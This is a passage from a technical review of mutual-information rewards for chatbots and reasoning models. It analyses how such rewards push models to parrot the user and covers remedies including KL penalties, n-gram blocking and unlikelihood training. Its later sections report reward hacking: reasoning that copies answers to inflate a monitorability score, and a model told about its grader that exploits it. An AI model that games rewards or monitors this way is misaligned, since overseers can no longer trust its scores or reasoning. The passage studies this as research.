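Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a general limit of this kind. Choosing the best of n samples moves the system's output away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most

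log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the limit for 16 samples is about 1.84. If a chatbot always gives a reply that originally had a probability of 0.001, its divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Reranking would need at least about 2,700 samples per message to reach that divergence.

Policy gradient has no such limit, because each update changes the model that generates the next samples. If a copy turns up once in a thousand samples and earns a high reward, its probability rises and it turns up more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the rate for an idealised learner that adjusts the probability of each complete output separately. For two outputs i and j,

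rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage, the output's reward minus the current average. Because the advantage is multiplied by the output's own probability, a rare output gains slowly at first and then faster as it becomes more common.

Suppose a copy earns a reward of 1 and all other replies, treated as a single alternative, earn 0. The formula then gives the time the copy's probability takes to rise from 0.001 to 0.9. About 88 per cent of that time passes before the probability reaches 0.01, so a developer who inspected samples early in such a run would see almost no copying.

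A real network would probably learn to copy faster than this. It does not store a separate probability for every reply, and it can use the same skill to repeat any message, so rewarding a copy of one message makes copies of others more likely. It also does not need to start with complete copies. With a logarithmic reward, each word it borrows can make the message easier to recover, so it can progress gradually from borrowing a few words to copying the message verbatim.

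### The best policy under a KL penalty

Regularised training limits how far a model can move from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. The DialoGPT team left it to future work. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. This happens even if the reward measures exactly what people want. A chatbot trained on the backward likelihood alone would therefore lose its variety of replies to any given message, whether or not the highest-scoring reply was a copy.

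With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

average of log p(S|T) − β × KL(π ‖ p(T|S))

where π is the trained model's distribution over replies and p(T|S) is the original forward model. Written out as a sum over replies, this equals

−β × Σ π(T) log [ π(T) / ( p(T|S) × p(S|T)^(1/β) ) ]

Apart from a constant, the sum is the KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, once that expression has been scaled to add up to one. The divergence is smallest when the two are the same, so the best policy is

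π(T) ∝ p(T|S) × p(S|T)^(1/β)

Korbak and colleagues interpret this kind of result as Bayesian inference. The original model provides the prior probability of each reply, and the reward acts as evidence that adjusts it.

The formula also connects training to reranking. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β/(1 + β), which does not change the order of the replies, gives

[β/(1 + β)] log p(T|S) + [1/(1 + β)] log p(S|T)

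This is the MMI-bidi score with λ = 1/(1 + β). The best penalised policy therefore gives the highest probability to the reply that MMI-bidi would choose from all possible strings. When β is 1, λ is 0.5. As β approaches zero, λ approaches 1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used to rerank DialoGPT's samples. Judges liked the replies selected with this setting from lists of 16, but when the policy could learn to produce any string, the same setting led it to copy the message.

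For the invented question about the bar, the trained model's output depends heavily on β. The table shows how that output is divided among the three replies from the earlier example, assuming that people echo the question with probability 10⁻⁵.

| β | λ | I don't know | Nothing at all | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 52.5% | 47.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 18.5% | 74.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.8% |

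Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 turns a model that mostly answers into one that mostly copies. If people echo the question with probability 10⁻³ and the near-copy's general probability stays at 10⁻⁹, both its probability under the original model and its backward likelihood are 100 times higher. The near-copy then gets 82 per cent of the probability at a β of 2 and 99.9 per cent at a β of 1.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for when a rare, high-reward output overtakes a common one. The two are equally likely when the gain in reward equals β times the loss in log-probability under the original model. In a small simulation, the rule predicted a switch at a β of about 0.132, and the trained model's more likely output did change between 0.15 and 0.10. In the example about the bar, the near-copy overtakes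 the short answer when β falls below 0.67.

They describe a β of 0.001 as common in current practice. With the backward log-likelihood as the reward, that would correspond to a λ of 0.999, at which the penalty would hardly restrain copying. It could still prevent a copy to which the original model assigned zero probability, since multiplying zero by any reward leaves zero, but language models rarely assign a string a probability of exactly zero.

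These formulas describe the best possible policy. A developer can stop training well before the model reaches it, and a stronger penalty can keep copying rare. But a penalty strong enough to prevent copying after one message may leave the reply to another message bland, because the same β applies to every message.

### Backward models trained on generated replies

In the methods described so far, the backward model was either fixed or trained on human conversations. AIM also trained it on the replies that the forward model produced during training. For each reply, training adjusted the backward model's weights to make the original message more probable given that reply.

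Pan, Yang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (2020) that this can bring bland replies back. If the forward model often produces "I don't know", the backward model is trained to recover messages from that reply and assigns them higher probabilities. The bland reply then gets a higher reward than it should, and training does less to steer the forward model away from it.

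The variational bound, however, gives a reason to train the backward model on the chatbot's own replies. The bound is closer to the true mutual information when q matches those replies, whether or not they resemble human ones. A well-trained backward model also can't make bland replies the best policy. If a chatbot gives the same reply to 1,000 equally common messages, the backward model can't do better on average than assign each message a probability of 1 in 1,000, so any reply that narrows down the possibilities can score higher. But a backward model trained mostly on bland replies may see too few specific ones to score them well.

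To test whether the backward model deteriorated, Pan and colleagues had it reconstruct messages from replies. They then compared the average word vector of each reconstruction with that of the real message, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

| Backward model | Reading generated replies | Reading human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after initial training | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Trained further on generated replies | 0.807 | 0.805 |
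| Trained adversarially | 0.776 | 0.820 |

Further training on generated replies lowered the score on human replies from 0.812 to 0.805. A drop fits the argument, but this one is tiny, and the test did not separate bland replies from specific ones. The result doesn't show that the backward model had started to reward "I don't know".

The third row shows the effect of their remedy, Adversarial Mutual Information (AMI), which gives the two models opposing objectives. The backward model learns to assign the message a high probability given a human reply and a low probability given a generated one. The forward model learns to raise the backward likelihood of its own replies while still training on human replies in the ordinary way. AMI reduces the penalty on generated replies that closely resemble the human one, so that the backward model does not learn to reject good replies. It also adds learned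 noise to the forward model's internal representation of the message, which makes the sampled replies more varied.

They tested AMI on PersonaChat, a collection of about 11,000 conversations in which crowdworkers played assigned characters. Similarity in this table is the match between the average word vectors of the generated and human replies.

| Training | LSTM similarity | LSTM distinct-2 | Transformer similarity | Transformer distinct-2 |
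|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.817 | 0.260 | 0.828 | 0.347 |
| MMI | 0.825 | 0.265 | 0.835 | 0.356 |
| AMI without noise | 0.851 | 0.287 | 0.859 | 0.372 |
| AMI | 0.858 | 0.294 | 0.869 | 0.385 |

Most of the improvement over MMI remained without the noise, so it came mainly from the adversarial training. Five judges compared replies to 120 conversation histories and preferred AMI to MMI by 54 to 28 per cent for the transformer and by 62 to 24 per cent for the LSTM. They still preferred human replies to those of the transformer with AMI, by 48 to 32 per cent. On English-to-German translation, AMI raised the transformer's BLEU from 26.7 to 28.5, while MMI raised it only to 26.9.

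AMI might also discourage copying. If the forward model began to repeat messages, the backward model would learn to assign those messages a low probability given a generated copy, and the reward for copying would fall. But human replies also repeat some of the user's words, and the backward model has to keep using those words to recover the message. It is unclear whether it could learn to ignore repeated words only in generated replies.

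Pan and colleagues did not report parroting in their transformers, including the one trained with ordinary MMI. Their two sample conversations contain no near-copies, though in one the MMI system abruptly asks about the other speaker's favourite colour. Parroting may therefore not be inevitable when a transformer trains on mutual information, but two samples are too few to tell how often it happened. They also found that AMI reached a higher variational lower bound than MMI, which they took as a sign of more mutual information or a more accurate backward model. More copying could also raise the bound, and without overlap figures for either system, we can't tell how much it did.

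## Objectives meant to reward relevance without copying

One test of any repair for the copying shortcut is the score a verbatim copy of the message would get under it. If the copy still scores highest, a system may copy little for other reasons, but a stronger model or longer training could bring the shortcut back. Some repairs replace the reward or the ranking score, while others leave the score alone and stop the search from producing text that repeats the user's words.

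### Inverse adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues, who measured the copying under MMI, proposed inverse adversarial training as an alternative. Ordinary adversarial training alters a model's input slightly and teaches the model to give the same output. The inverse version rewards a chatbot for replies that fit the real dialogue history but not an altered one. This should favor relevant replies over ones like "I don't know", which fit both histories equally well.

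Training starts from a model that has already learned from human replies in the usual way. One update has four steps:

1. The training program alters the history S to make a second version, S′. It may reorder, drop or cut off whole utterances, or replace each one with a random utterance with a probability of 30 per cent. Within utterances, it may reorder the words, drop or replace 30 per cent of them, or remove all the nouns or all the verbs.
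2. The chatbot computes the log-probability of a reply T after each version. The reward is the difference, R = log p(T|S) − log p(T|S′).
3. The optimiser makes T more probable after the real history, in proportion to R.
4. If R is below a set margin M, the optimiser also makes T less probable after the altered history, in proportion to the shortfall.

Suppose a specific reply has a log-probability of −8 after the real history and −13 after the altered one. Its reward is the difference, 5. "I don't know" might have a log-probability of −3 after both, for a reward of 0. With a margin of 2, only "I don't know" incurs the penalty.

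Training alternates between using a human reply as T and using one the chatbot has just generated. Zhou and colleagues considered a simpler method that would raise the probability of the human reply after the real history and lower it after the altered one. They rejected it partly because dialogue networks are barely sensitive to changes in the history, so training would both raise and lower the probability of the same reply given almost the same input. The simpler method would also treat dull and good human replies alike.

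### The reward for a verbatim copy

Suppose that step 1 always replaced the whole history with a random one. The average reward for a reply would then be

log p(T|S) − average of log p(T|S′)

The reply's general probability, p(T), is the average of p(T|S′) over all histories. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the reward is at least as large as

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

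which is the pointwise mutual information. The two are close when the reply's probability varies little from one history to another.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proved the corresponding result for the average over all pairs. The average is an upper bound on mutual information, and it equals mutual information only when the two variables are independent. They designed the bound for reducing mutual information, and minimizing an upper bound is a sound way to do that. Maximizing it is less sound because the bound can rise while mutual information stays the same.

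Copies gain most from the difference between pointwise mutual information and the average reward. In the invented example about the bar, the near-copy had a probability of 10⁻⁵ after the question and 10⁻⁹ in general. This would be the case if the question made up one history in 10,000 and the near-copy had a probability of only 10⁻¹² after any other history. In base-10 logarithms, the near-copy's pointwise mutual information is then 4, but its average reward is about 7. If "Nothing at all" has a probability of 0.01 after one history in 200 and 0.00005 after the rest, its pointwise mutual information is 2 and its average reward is about 2.3. The near-copy therefore leads by 2 in pointwise mutual information but by about 4.7 in average reward.

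The reward also has no fixed upper limit, because log p(T|S′) can fall indefinitely as a reply becomes less likely after other histories. Mutual information, by contrast, cannot exceed the entropy of the messages. With fully replaced histories, this objective therefore rewards copying at least as strongly as MMI does.

### Why the measured copying did not rise

Inverse adversarial training did not increase copying. Overlap with the last utterance was slightly lower than the likelihood model's on both collections (15.4 against 15.6 per cent on DailyDialog). The training did change the output in other ways, raising distinct-2 on DailyDialog slightly more than MMI-bidi had.

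The altered histories may explain part of this, because most of the changes leave many of the user's words in place. If the program drops 30 per cent of a ten-word message, about seven words remain for the chatbot to copy. The copy's probability then falls less than it would with a random history, so its reward is smaller. If it falls by less than the margin, the copy gets the same penalty as "I don't know". But a real answer also loses less probability when most of the message remains, so partial changes should reduce the copy's advantage over a real answer without necessarily reversing it.

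The human replies probably also limit copying. When T is a human reply, training can reward a copy only if a person wrote it. These iterations also keep the chatbot close to ordinary conversation, much as a KL penalty would. Verbatim copies were presumably rare at the start, so training may have ended before the chatbot produced enough of them to reinforce copying.

The overlap figure may also have missed some copying, because it counts only words from the last utterance, while the reward depends on the whole history. In one sample, the history included a question about how long the drive to London would take, followed by a remark about a company car. The chatbot replied "No, I don't think we can arrive on time", which answers the earlier question. That reply is not a copy, but it shows that the training can draw replies towards earlier utterances.

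To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time and had people rate the results from 1 to 5.

| Version | Fluency | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.86 | 3.02 | 3.36 |
| Without human replies | 2.68 | 2.91 | 3.34 |
| Without the chatbot's own replies | 2.91 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| Without the reward | 2.74 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| Without the penalty | 2.88 | 2.82 | 3.26 |
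| Without utterance-level changes | 2.82 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
| Without word-level changes | 2.85 | 2.84 | 3.28 |

If human replies were the main restraint on copying, the version without them should copy more. Overlap scores would have tested this directly, but they did not report them for these versions. The ratings are weak evidence that it did not copy more. Raters had marked MMI down for repeated words when judging diversity, yet this version scored almost the same for diversity as the full method. Its main loss was in fluency.

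The full method scored 3.02 for fluency in the main comparison but 2.86 here, so small differences in the table mean little. Two differences are larger. Removing the reward lowered diversity by 0.24, and removing the utterance-level changes lowered consistency by 0.31, almost to the likelihood model's 2.69.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had come to depend more on the history. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, for human replies after real and altered histories. On DailyDialog, altering the history raised the chatbot's perplexity by 3.69 and the likelihood model's by 2.71. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.65 and 1.18, so this difference could be chance. On OpenSubtitles the increases were 2.37 and 1.94, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.33. The evidence that the method worked as designed is therefore fairly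 weak, and the overlap might be low partly because the reward had only a modest effect.

### A classifier that has hardly ever seen a copy

The PLATO chatbots, from the Chinese company Baidu, choose among candidate replies with a classifier. Bao, He and colleagues (2019), in *PLATO*, trained it together with the chatbot in a single network. For each conversation in the training data, the network received the real reply with the label 1 and a randomly chosen reply with the label 0. If c(S,T) is the probability that it gives to the label 1, and T⁻ is the random reply, training minimises

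−log c(S,T) − log [1 − c(S,T⁻)]

To reply, the chatbot generates 20 candidates, one for each value of a hidden variable that represents the speaker's intention, and uses the one the classifier scores highest. For PLATO-2, Bao and colleagues moved the classifier into a separate network and also trained it to fill in masked words.

They argued that the classifier avoids both the bland replies of the forward score and the copying of the backward score because it scores the message and the reply together. But scoring them together doesn't by itself give copies a low score. A perfect classifier ranks replies by pointwise mutual information, so on ordinary conversation data it would also rank copies highly.

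Bao and colleagues removed near-copies from the training data, which could lower a copy's score because copies almost never appear with the label 1. Copies rarely appear with the label 0 either, because a random reply seldom repeats the message. Bao and colleagues also removed any message that occurred more than 100 times, so among 684 million English examples, the chance that a random reply exactly matches a given message is at most about one in seven million. A full pass through the data would therefore include at most about 100 exact copies with the label 0.

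The score such a classifier gives a copy therefore depends on how it generalises. In its training data, real replies usually share a topic and some vocabulary with the message, and random ones usually do not. A network could extend this pattern to replies that share every word with the message, and score copies very highly. Bao and colleagues did not publish a test of this. Their chatbot learned from the same cleaned data and probably produced few copies for the classifier to choose.

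Fedorenko and colleagues did run the test on Replika's retrieval system, which ranked users' own messages near the top until training included them as wrong answers. Their other results show that the choice of wrong answers matters. They trained another version on "hard" wrong answers, replies that the system scored almost as highly as the real one. This version ranked the user's own message even higher than the version trained on random replies did. When the program could also choose messages as hard wrong answers, copies made up to half of its selections, which suggests that the system was especially likely to mistake copies for right answers.

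After this training, the copied message still scored higher on average than the real reply, by 0.09 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. This is compatible with the copy's much lower rank, because the real reply reached the top ten for only 53 per cent of messages. Training on copies had pushed many other candidates above both.

A simpler remedy, deleting any candidate reply identical to the message, worked almost as well. When Fedorenko and colleagues applied this filter to the version trained on random replies, average precision, which measures how near the top the right answers come, rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Training on copies raised it to 0.17. However, the system trained on copies could still repeat the message when that was appropriate. Its third choice in reply to "Hello." was "Hello", which the filter would have deleted.

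These results come from an older design that encodes the message and the reply separately. PLATO's classifier processes both together, so it could learn to recognise a copy more easily, though it would still need examples to learn from.

### Blocking repeated phrases

N-gram blocking acts directly on the search. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) describes the original form of blocking, in which beam search discards any unfinished reply that contains the same n-gram twice. Context blocking extends the rule to n-grams from the conversation so far. With n set to 3, the search discards a reply as soon as it contains a three-token sequence that either speaker has already used.

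This rule prevents a system from producing a verbatim copy of three or more tokens, but it does not change how replies are scored. If the objective still favours copying, the best-scoring reply that the rule permits may be a reworded copy. The near-copy "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night" breaks the rule because it shares "in the bar" and several other sequences with the question. "I did nothing at the bar with him last night" shares no three-word sequence with the question, though six of its ten words come from it.

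See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tried to make a chatbot's replies more relevant by adding a bonus, at each step of the search for a reply, for words whose vectors resembled the vector of the user's last utterance. On its own, the bonus led the chatbot to parrot the user, so they banned every two-word sequence the user had said, along with repeated sequences within the reply.

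The bans stopped the copying. With a moderate bonus, the chatbot answered "Do you go get coffee often" with "I do, usually at starbucks." With a large one, it answered "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." With copying blocked, the large bonus led the search to list related words instead. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each version and rated it from 1 to 4.

| Weight of the bonus | Similarity to the message | Listening | Making sense |
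|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 2.70 |

Human replies had an average similarity of 0.17, so even the moderate bonus pushed the chatbot's similarity far above the human level. People found it a worse listener as its replies became more similar to what they had said. The bonus shared a weakness with mutual-information scores, because it measured a reply's connection to the message but not whether the reply added anything.

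A complete ban also prevents repetition that occurs in human conversation. In the human data, 5.1 per cent of two-word sequences repeated something the partner had said, compared with 12.9 per cent for the chatbot with ordinary beam search and zero with the ban. See and colleagues found that the stricter bans, without any bonus, gave better ratings than their standard settings. Engagingness was 3.01 with the stricter bans and 2.89 with the standard settings, a small difference for groups of this size, and the stricter settings also banned repetition within the reply.

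Blocks do the most harm when a good reply has to reuse the user's words. A system with a three-token block cannot confirm an order for "two large pizzas" or mention New York City after the user has done so. It also could not have repeated the pupil's remark about the seeds, as the teacher did in Demszky and colleagues' example of high uptake. See and colleagues measured a related problem when they penalised two-word sequences from the chatbot's own earlier turns. A version meant to ask a question in every turn did so 97.7 per cent of the time without controls on repetition and 79.7 per cent with them, mainly because the controls discouraged it from reusing phrases such as "do you" and "what is". They raised the rate to 99.5 per cent by applying the two-word penalty only when choosing among finished candidates, which allowed somewhat more repetition.

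There is little direct evidence that context blocking improves conversation. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) tested it on Blender in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They had the chatbot talk to itself and asked people which version they would rather talk to. Stopping replies from repeating three-token sequences from the conversation split the votes 50 to 50. Blocking repetition within replies won by 54 to 46 per cent, and doing both won by 59 to 41, but none of these results was statistically significant. In the same tests, forcing replies to be at least 20 tokens long won by 83 to 17 per cent.

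Roller and colleagues kept both blocks anyway. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022) later also blocked three-token sequences from the context when generating replies. *EVA2.0* (2022), which describes a Chinese chatbot, considered a similar rule for the dialogue history. A block is easy to add because it needs no new training.

### Training against copied phrases

Unlikelihood training changes the model's objective. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* applies it to copying by having the model generate a reply and marking every token that belongs to an n-gram already present in the context. For each marked token, training adds a cost of

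−log (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. With natural logarithms, a copied token with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 0.1. Training combines this cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, with the ordinary likelihood of human replies.

A verbatim copy now scores poorly under the objective itself, because every token in it incurs the penalty. The likelihood term counteracts this penalty where people do reuse words, so a useful repetition can keep some of its probability, whereas a block would rule it out entirely.

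The researchers tested the method on conversations between people playing assigned characters and conversations in which one speaker consults Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of n-grams in the replies that also occur in the context. F1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the human reply.

| Conversations and search | Copied, likelihood | Copied, unlikelihood | F1, likelihood | F1, unlikelihood |
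|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned characters, greedy | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| Wikipedia, greedy | 44.1 | 22.9 | 0.368 | 0.346 |
| Wikipedia, beam of 5 | 58.2 | 27.0 | 0.373 | 0.345 |

Copying fell by roughly half or more in every case, including with beam search, which the researchers had not used during this training. In the Wikipedia conversations, copying remained above the human level of 16.0 per cent. F1 fell most in these conversations, where a good reply often has to use words from the passage. The method counts such words as copies, like words repeated from the user, so some of the copying it removed was probably useful.

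In the Wikipedia conversations, training against copying also made the model repeat itself more. With greedy search, the share of n-grams that repeated earlier parts of the same reply rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent. Penalising both kinds of repetition reduced this to 0.9 per cent, but copying from the context then fell only to 31.3 per cent. People judged versions trained against self-repetition and against overused words, but not the version trained against copying, so it is unclear whether users would prefer its replies.

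Roller and colleagues tried a more selective penalty in Blender, applying it to n-grams only when the model used them more often than people did. This could allow a normal amount of repetition, though they aimed it at overused phrases in general, not at words taken from the user. They described their first results as inconclusive.

None of these experiments combined the penalty with a reward for backward likelihood, which would encourage repetition because each repeated word can make the message easier to recover. Rare words help most. If the backward model would otherwise give a name in the message a probability of one in 10,000, repeating the name could add about 13 bits to the reward. Repeating a common word with a probability of one in ten could add only about 3 bits. A fixed penalty of 5 bits per repeated word would discourage the chatbot from reusing common words but still let it gain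 by repeating names and other rare words. A penalty large enough to stop it from copying a message full of rare words would also stop it from using a single name that the answer needed.

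## Mutual-information rewards for reasoning, strategies and labels

A chatbot can easily copy the user's message because the message is part of its input. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied mutual information and related scores to other pairs of texts, such as a language model's reasoning and its answer. Copying is just as easy with some of these pairs, but with others there is nothing to copy or copying brings little reward.

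### Scoring a question from its answer

The mathematics reranker of Yin and colleagues most resembles the dialogue systems, because a solution can raise its backward likelihood by restating the problem. Yin and colleagues proved that their combined score ranks a correct solution above a faulty one if the forward model assigns the two about the same likelihood and the problem is harder to recover from the faulty one. The second condition can fail when the faulty solution restates the whole problem and then makes an arithmetic mistake.

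They also used the score during the search, keeping the partial solutions that scored best after each step. With the model OpenMath2, this solved two of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 exam, while reranking complete solutions solved five and greedy search solved three. Yin and colleagues think the search discarded partly correct solutions too early. A first step that only restates the problem would score well, so copying may also have contributed to the poor result.

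Their main results are accuracies, which show that copying did not dominate, because a solution that only restated the problem would contain no answer. The accuracies don't show how often the reranker preferred a solution because it repeated more of the problem.

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) describes a method that scores each answer option with a model trained to read from right to left. One version uses only the probability of the question given the option. The model can't copy the question because it scores fixed options instead of writing an answer, but an option that happens to share words with the question might still get a higher score.

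### Reasoning that contains the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, rewarded mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, so that a reader of the reasoning could better predict what the model would do. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and answer O, they aimed to increase I(O;Z|X), the information the reasoning gives about the answer beyond what the prompt already gives.

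They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and gave response i the score

log p(oᵢ|zᵢ, x) − log [ (1/16) Σ p(oᵢ|zₖ, x) ]

where the sum runs over the reasoning in all 16 responses. The first term is the log-probability of the answer after its own reasoning. The second uses the answer's average probability across all the reasoning in the group. Anwar and colleagues divided the score by the length of the answer, multiplied it by a constant, capped it and added it to the reward for the task.

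They worried that strong optimisation could make the reasoning copy the answer. However, they did not expect verbatim copying to be stable, because language models already tend to reason step by step and the answer is not yet settled when the model writes its reasoning.

The second reason is not very strong, because a model can write an answer in its reasoning and then repeat it as the final answer. The final answer is then the copy, but the score is the same.

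The comparison with the other responses is a better safeguard. Suppose the reasoning always states the answer and the model always repeats it. If all 16 responses give the same answer, each response's reasoning makes that answer certain, so every response scores log 1, or zero. If four responses give it and the rest give other answers, each of the four scores log 4, or two bits. For every response to score the maximum of four bits, all 16 answers must differ. In dialogue, the limit on the reward was the entropy of the users' messages, which the chatbot could not change. Here the model could raise the limit by varying its answers, but on a question with one right answer that would lower its task reward.

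The cap also weakens the incentive to copy. In the three main experiments, the reward stopped rising once the score reached a cap of 0.025 to 0.033 per token of the answer. By the end of training, the average estimates were 0.030 to 0.069, above the cap in each experiment. If those averages are also per token, more copying would not have raised the reward for a typical response.

### How often the reasoning contained the answer

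Anwar and colleagues measured how often the reasoning contained the complete answer word for word. They compared models trained with the mutual-information reward with models trained only on whether their answers were correct.

| Task | Trained on correctness | Trained with the mutual-information reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 0% | 0% |
| Hard mathematics problems | 83.7% | 76.1% |
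| Translating theorems into Lean | 0% | 53.0% |

The high figures for mathematics are normal, because the model usually works out the answer in its reasoning and then repeats it. The exception is Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where the share of responses whose reasoning and answer had at least five consecutive tokens in common also rose, from 7.7 to 90.3 per cent.

In the main text, the researchers report that they found no gaming of this kind. This conclusion depends on their interpretation of the copied statements in the Lean result as drafts. A copied statement typically began 58 per cent of the way through the reasoning and ended at 78 per cent, so it did not replace the rest. After they deleted all the copied passages, the reasoning was still about four times as long as the comparison model's, and the monitor, a language model that judged the reasoning, was about as accurate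 as before.

Drafting is a plausible explanation, since faithful, error-free Lean statements are hard to write. But the model corrected itself in only 4.8 per cent of responses, so most drafts probably went into the answer unchanged. The mutual-information reward may have encouraged the drafts because a theorem can have many translations, so it helps to state the chosen one in advance. That can't be the whole explanation, because Python programs vary too and the model never copied a complete one.

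### Prompts that revealed the grader

A model might also fail to copy because it has no information about what the reward measures. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimator and how to exploit it. A second language model then labelled responses as gaming if they showed a deliberate attempt to exploit the grader.

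| Reward and prompt | Score | Two or more copies of the answer | Labelled as gaming | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, standard prompt | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 81.6% |
| Mutual information, told what it rewards | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 91.3% |
| Mutual information, told how to exploit it | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Task only, standard prompt | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
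| Task only, told how to exploit it | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% |

The model rarely gamed the reward openly. In one instance, its reasoning included the remark that a matching answer "yields high MI". Repeated copying was much more common, but the gaming label covers it only when the output shows an intention to game the reward. With the prompt that explained the exploit, 26.0 per cent of responses contained repeated copies under the mutual-information reward, compared with 2.0 per cent under the task reward, so the prompt alone does not explain the copying. Anwar and colleagues did not run this task-reward control for the prompt that produced the most copies.

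The copying raised the score by only about a quarter, which Anwar and colleagues did not consider a meaningful difference. They attribute the small gain to comparing responses within each group, because repeating an answer earns little if the other responses lead to the same answer. The model did not appear to vary its answers to get around this, since a standard measure of similarity between responses hardly changed. The copying also did little visible harm. Accuracy was higher than with the standard prompt, and a judge's rating of how completely the reasoning explained the answer fell from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4 in the group that copied most.

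The training method in *GeneralThinker* (2026) restricts copying more directly. It removes the model's own answer from each response, puts the correct one in its place and uses its log-probability as the reward:

log p(a*|x, z)

where a* is the correct answer. The model has not seen a* when it writes its reasoning, so it has nothing to copy. Stating an answer in the reasoning helps only if the answer is right, or at least makes the right one more likely.

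### Strategy numbers and varied solutions

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used mutual information to make a model try different approaches to the same problem. If a program can check each answer, five attempts are more useful when they differ, but training on correctness alone tends to make them alike. Shah and colleagues put a prefix such as "Strategy 3" before each question, with the number drawn at random from 1 to 5, and rewarded solutions that depended on the number.

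For a question x, a strategy number z and a solution with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the reward is the sum over all tokens of

log p(yₜ|x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log [ (1/5) Σ p(yₜ|x, z′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum in the second term runs over the five possible numbers z′. A token earns nothing if it is equally likely under every number. If it is certain under its own number and impossible under the others, it earns log 5, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms.

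A model could therefore increase its reward by writing its strategy number at the start of the solution. Mutual information would limit the gain to log 5 for the whole solution, because that is the entropy of the strategy number, and one marker would be enough to reach that limit. The token-level reward has no such limit because it gives the five numbers equal weight at every token, even after the text has revealed which one applies. If the model would write "3" again under strategy 3 but switch to "2" under strategy 2, and so on, every repetition adds another log 5 to the reward.

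Shah and colleagues did not report how often solutions contained their strategy number. Their appendix prints two solutions under the headings "Strategy 1" and "Strategy 3", which they may have added themselves. Both solutions copy out the problem and then do the same three calculations. The main difference is that the second introduces letters for the unknown quantities.

One of the paper's results suggests that a single token may sometimes have earned almost the whole reward. For two runs with Qwen 2.5-7B, the average mutual-information reward near the end of training was 8.05, which is five times log 5 to two decimal places. One of these runs gave the reward a weight of 5. If 8.05 includes that weight, an average solution earned as much as one token that perfectly identified its strategy. That token need not be the strategy's number, since a different opening word for each strategy would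 work as well. The evidence is only circumstantial, because a cap on the reward could also produce 8.05. The paper also reports identical results for both runs, so one entry may be a mistake.

Other differences were easier to see. One Qwen model answered in Spanish or Chinese under some strategy numbers and in programming syntax under others. A Llama model wrote chaotic, self-referential text under strategy 1 and tended to start by repeating the problem under strategy 3. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that differences between tokens often reflect format or wording more than method. They also tried a reward based on the meaning of the whole solution, but it made training unstable.

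### Gains and losses from strategy numbers

Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 primary-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them on 500 others. R1 here is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Qwen, one | Qwen, five | Llama, one | Llama, five | R1, one | R1, five |
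|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 90.4 | 31.2 | 70.4 |
| Correctness | 58.5 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 93.2 | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| Correctness and mutual information | 64.7 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 | 20.4 | 60.6 |
| Mutual information alone | 61.6 | 91.2 | 75.2 | 91.2 | 21.8 | 62.0 |
| Mutual information with a KL penalty | 55.0 | 90.0 | 77.6 | 92.8 | 30.2 | 71.2 |

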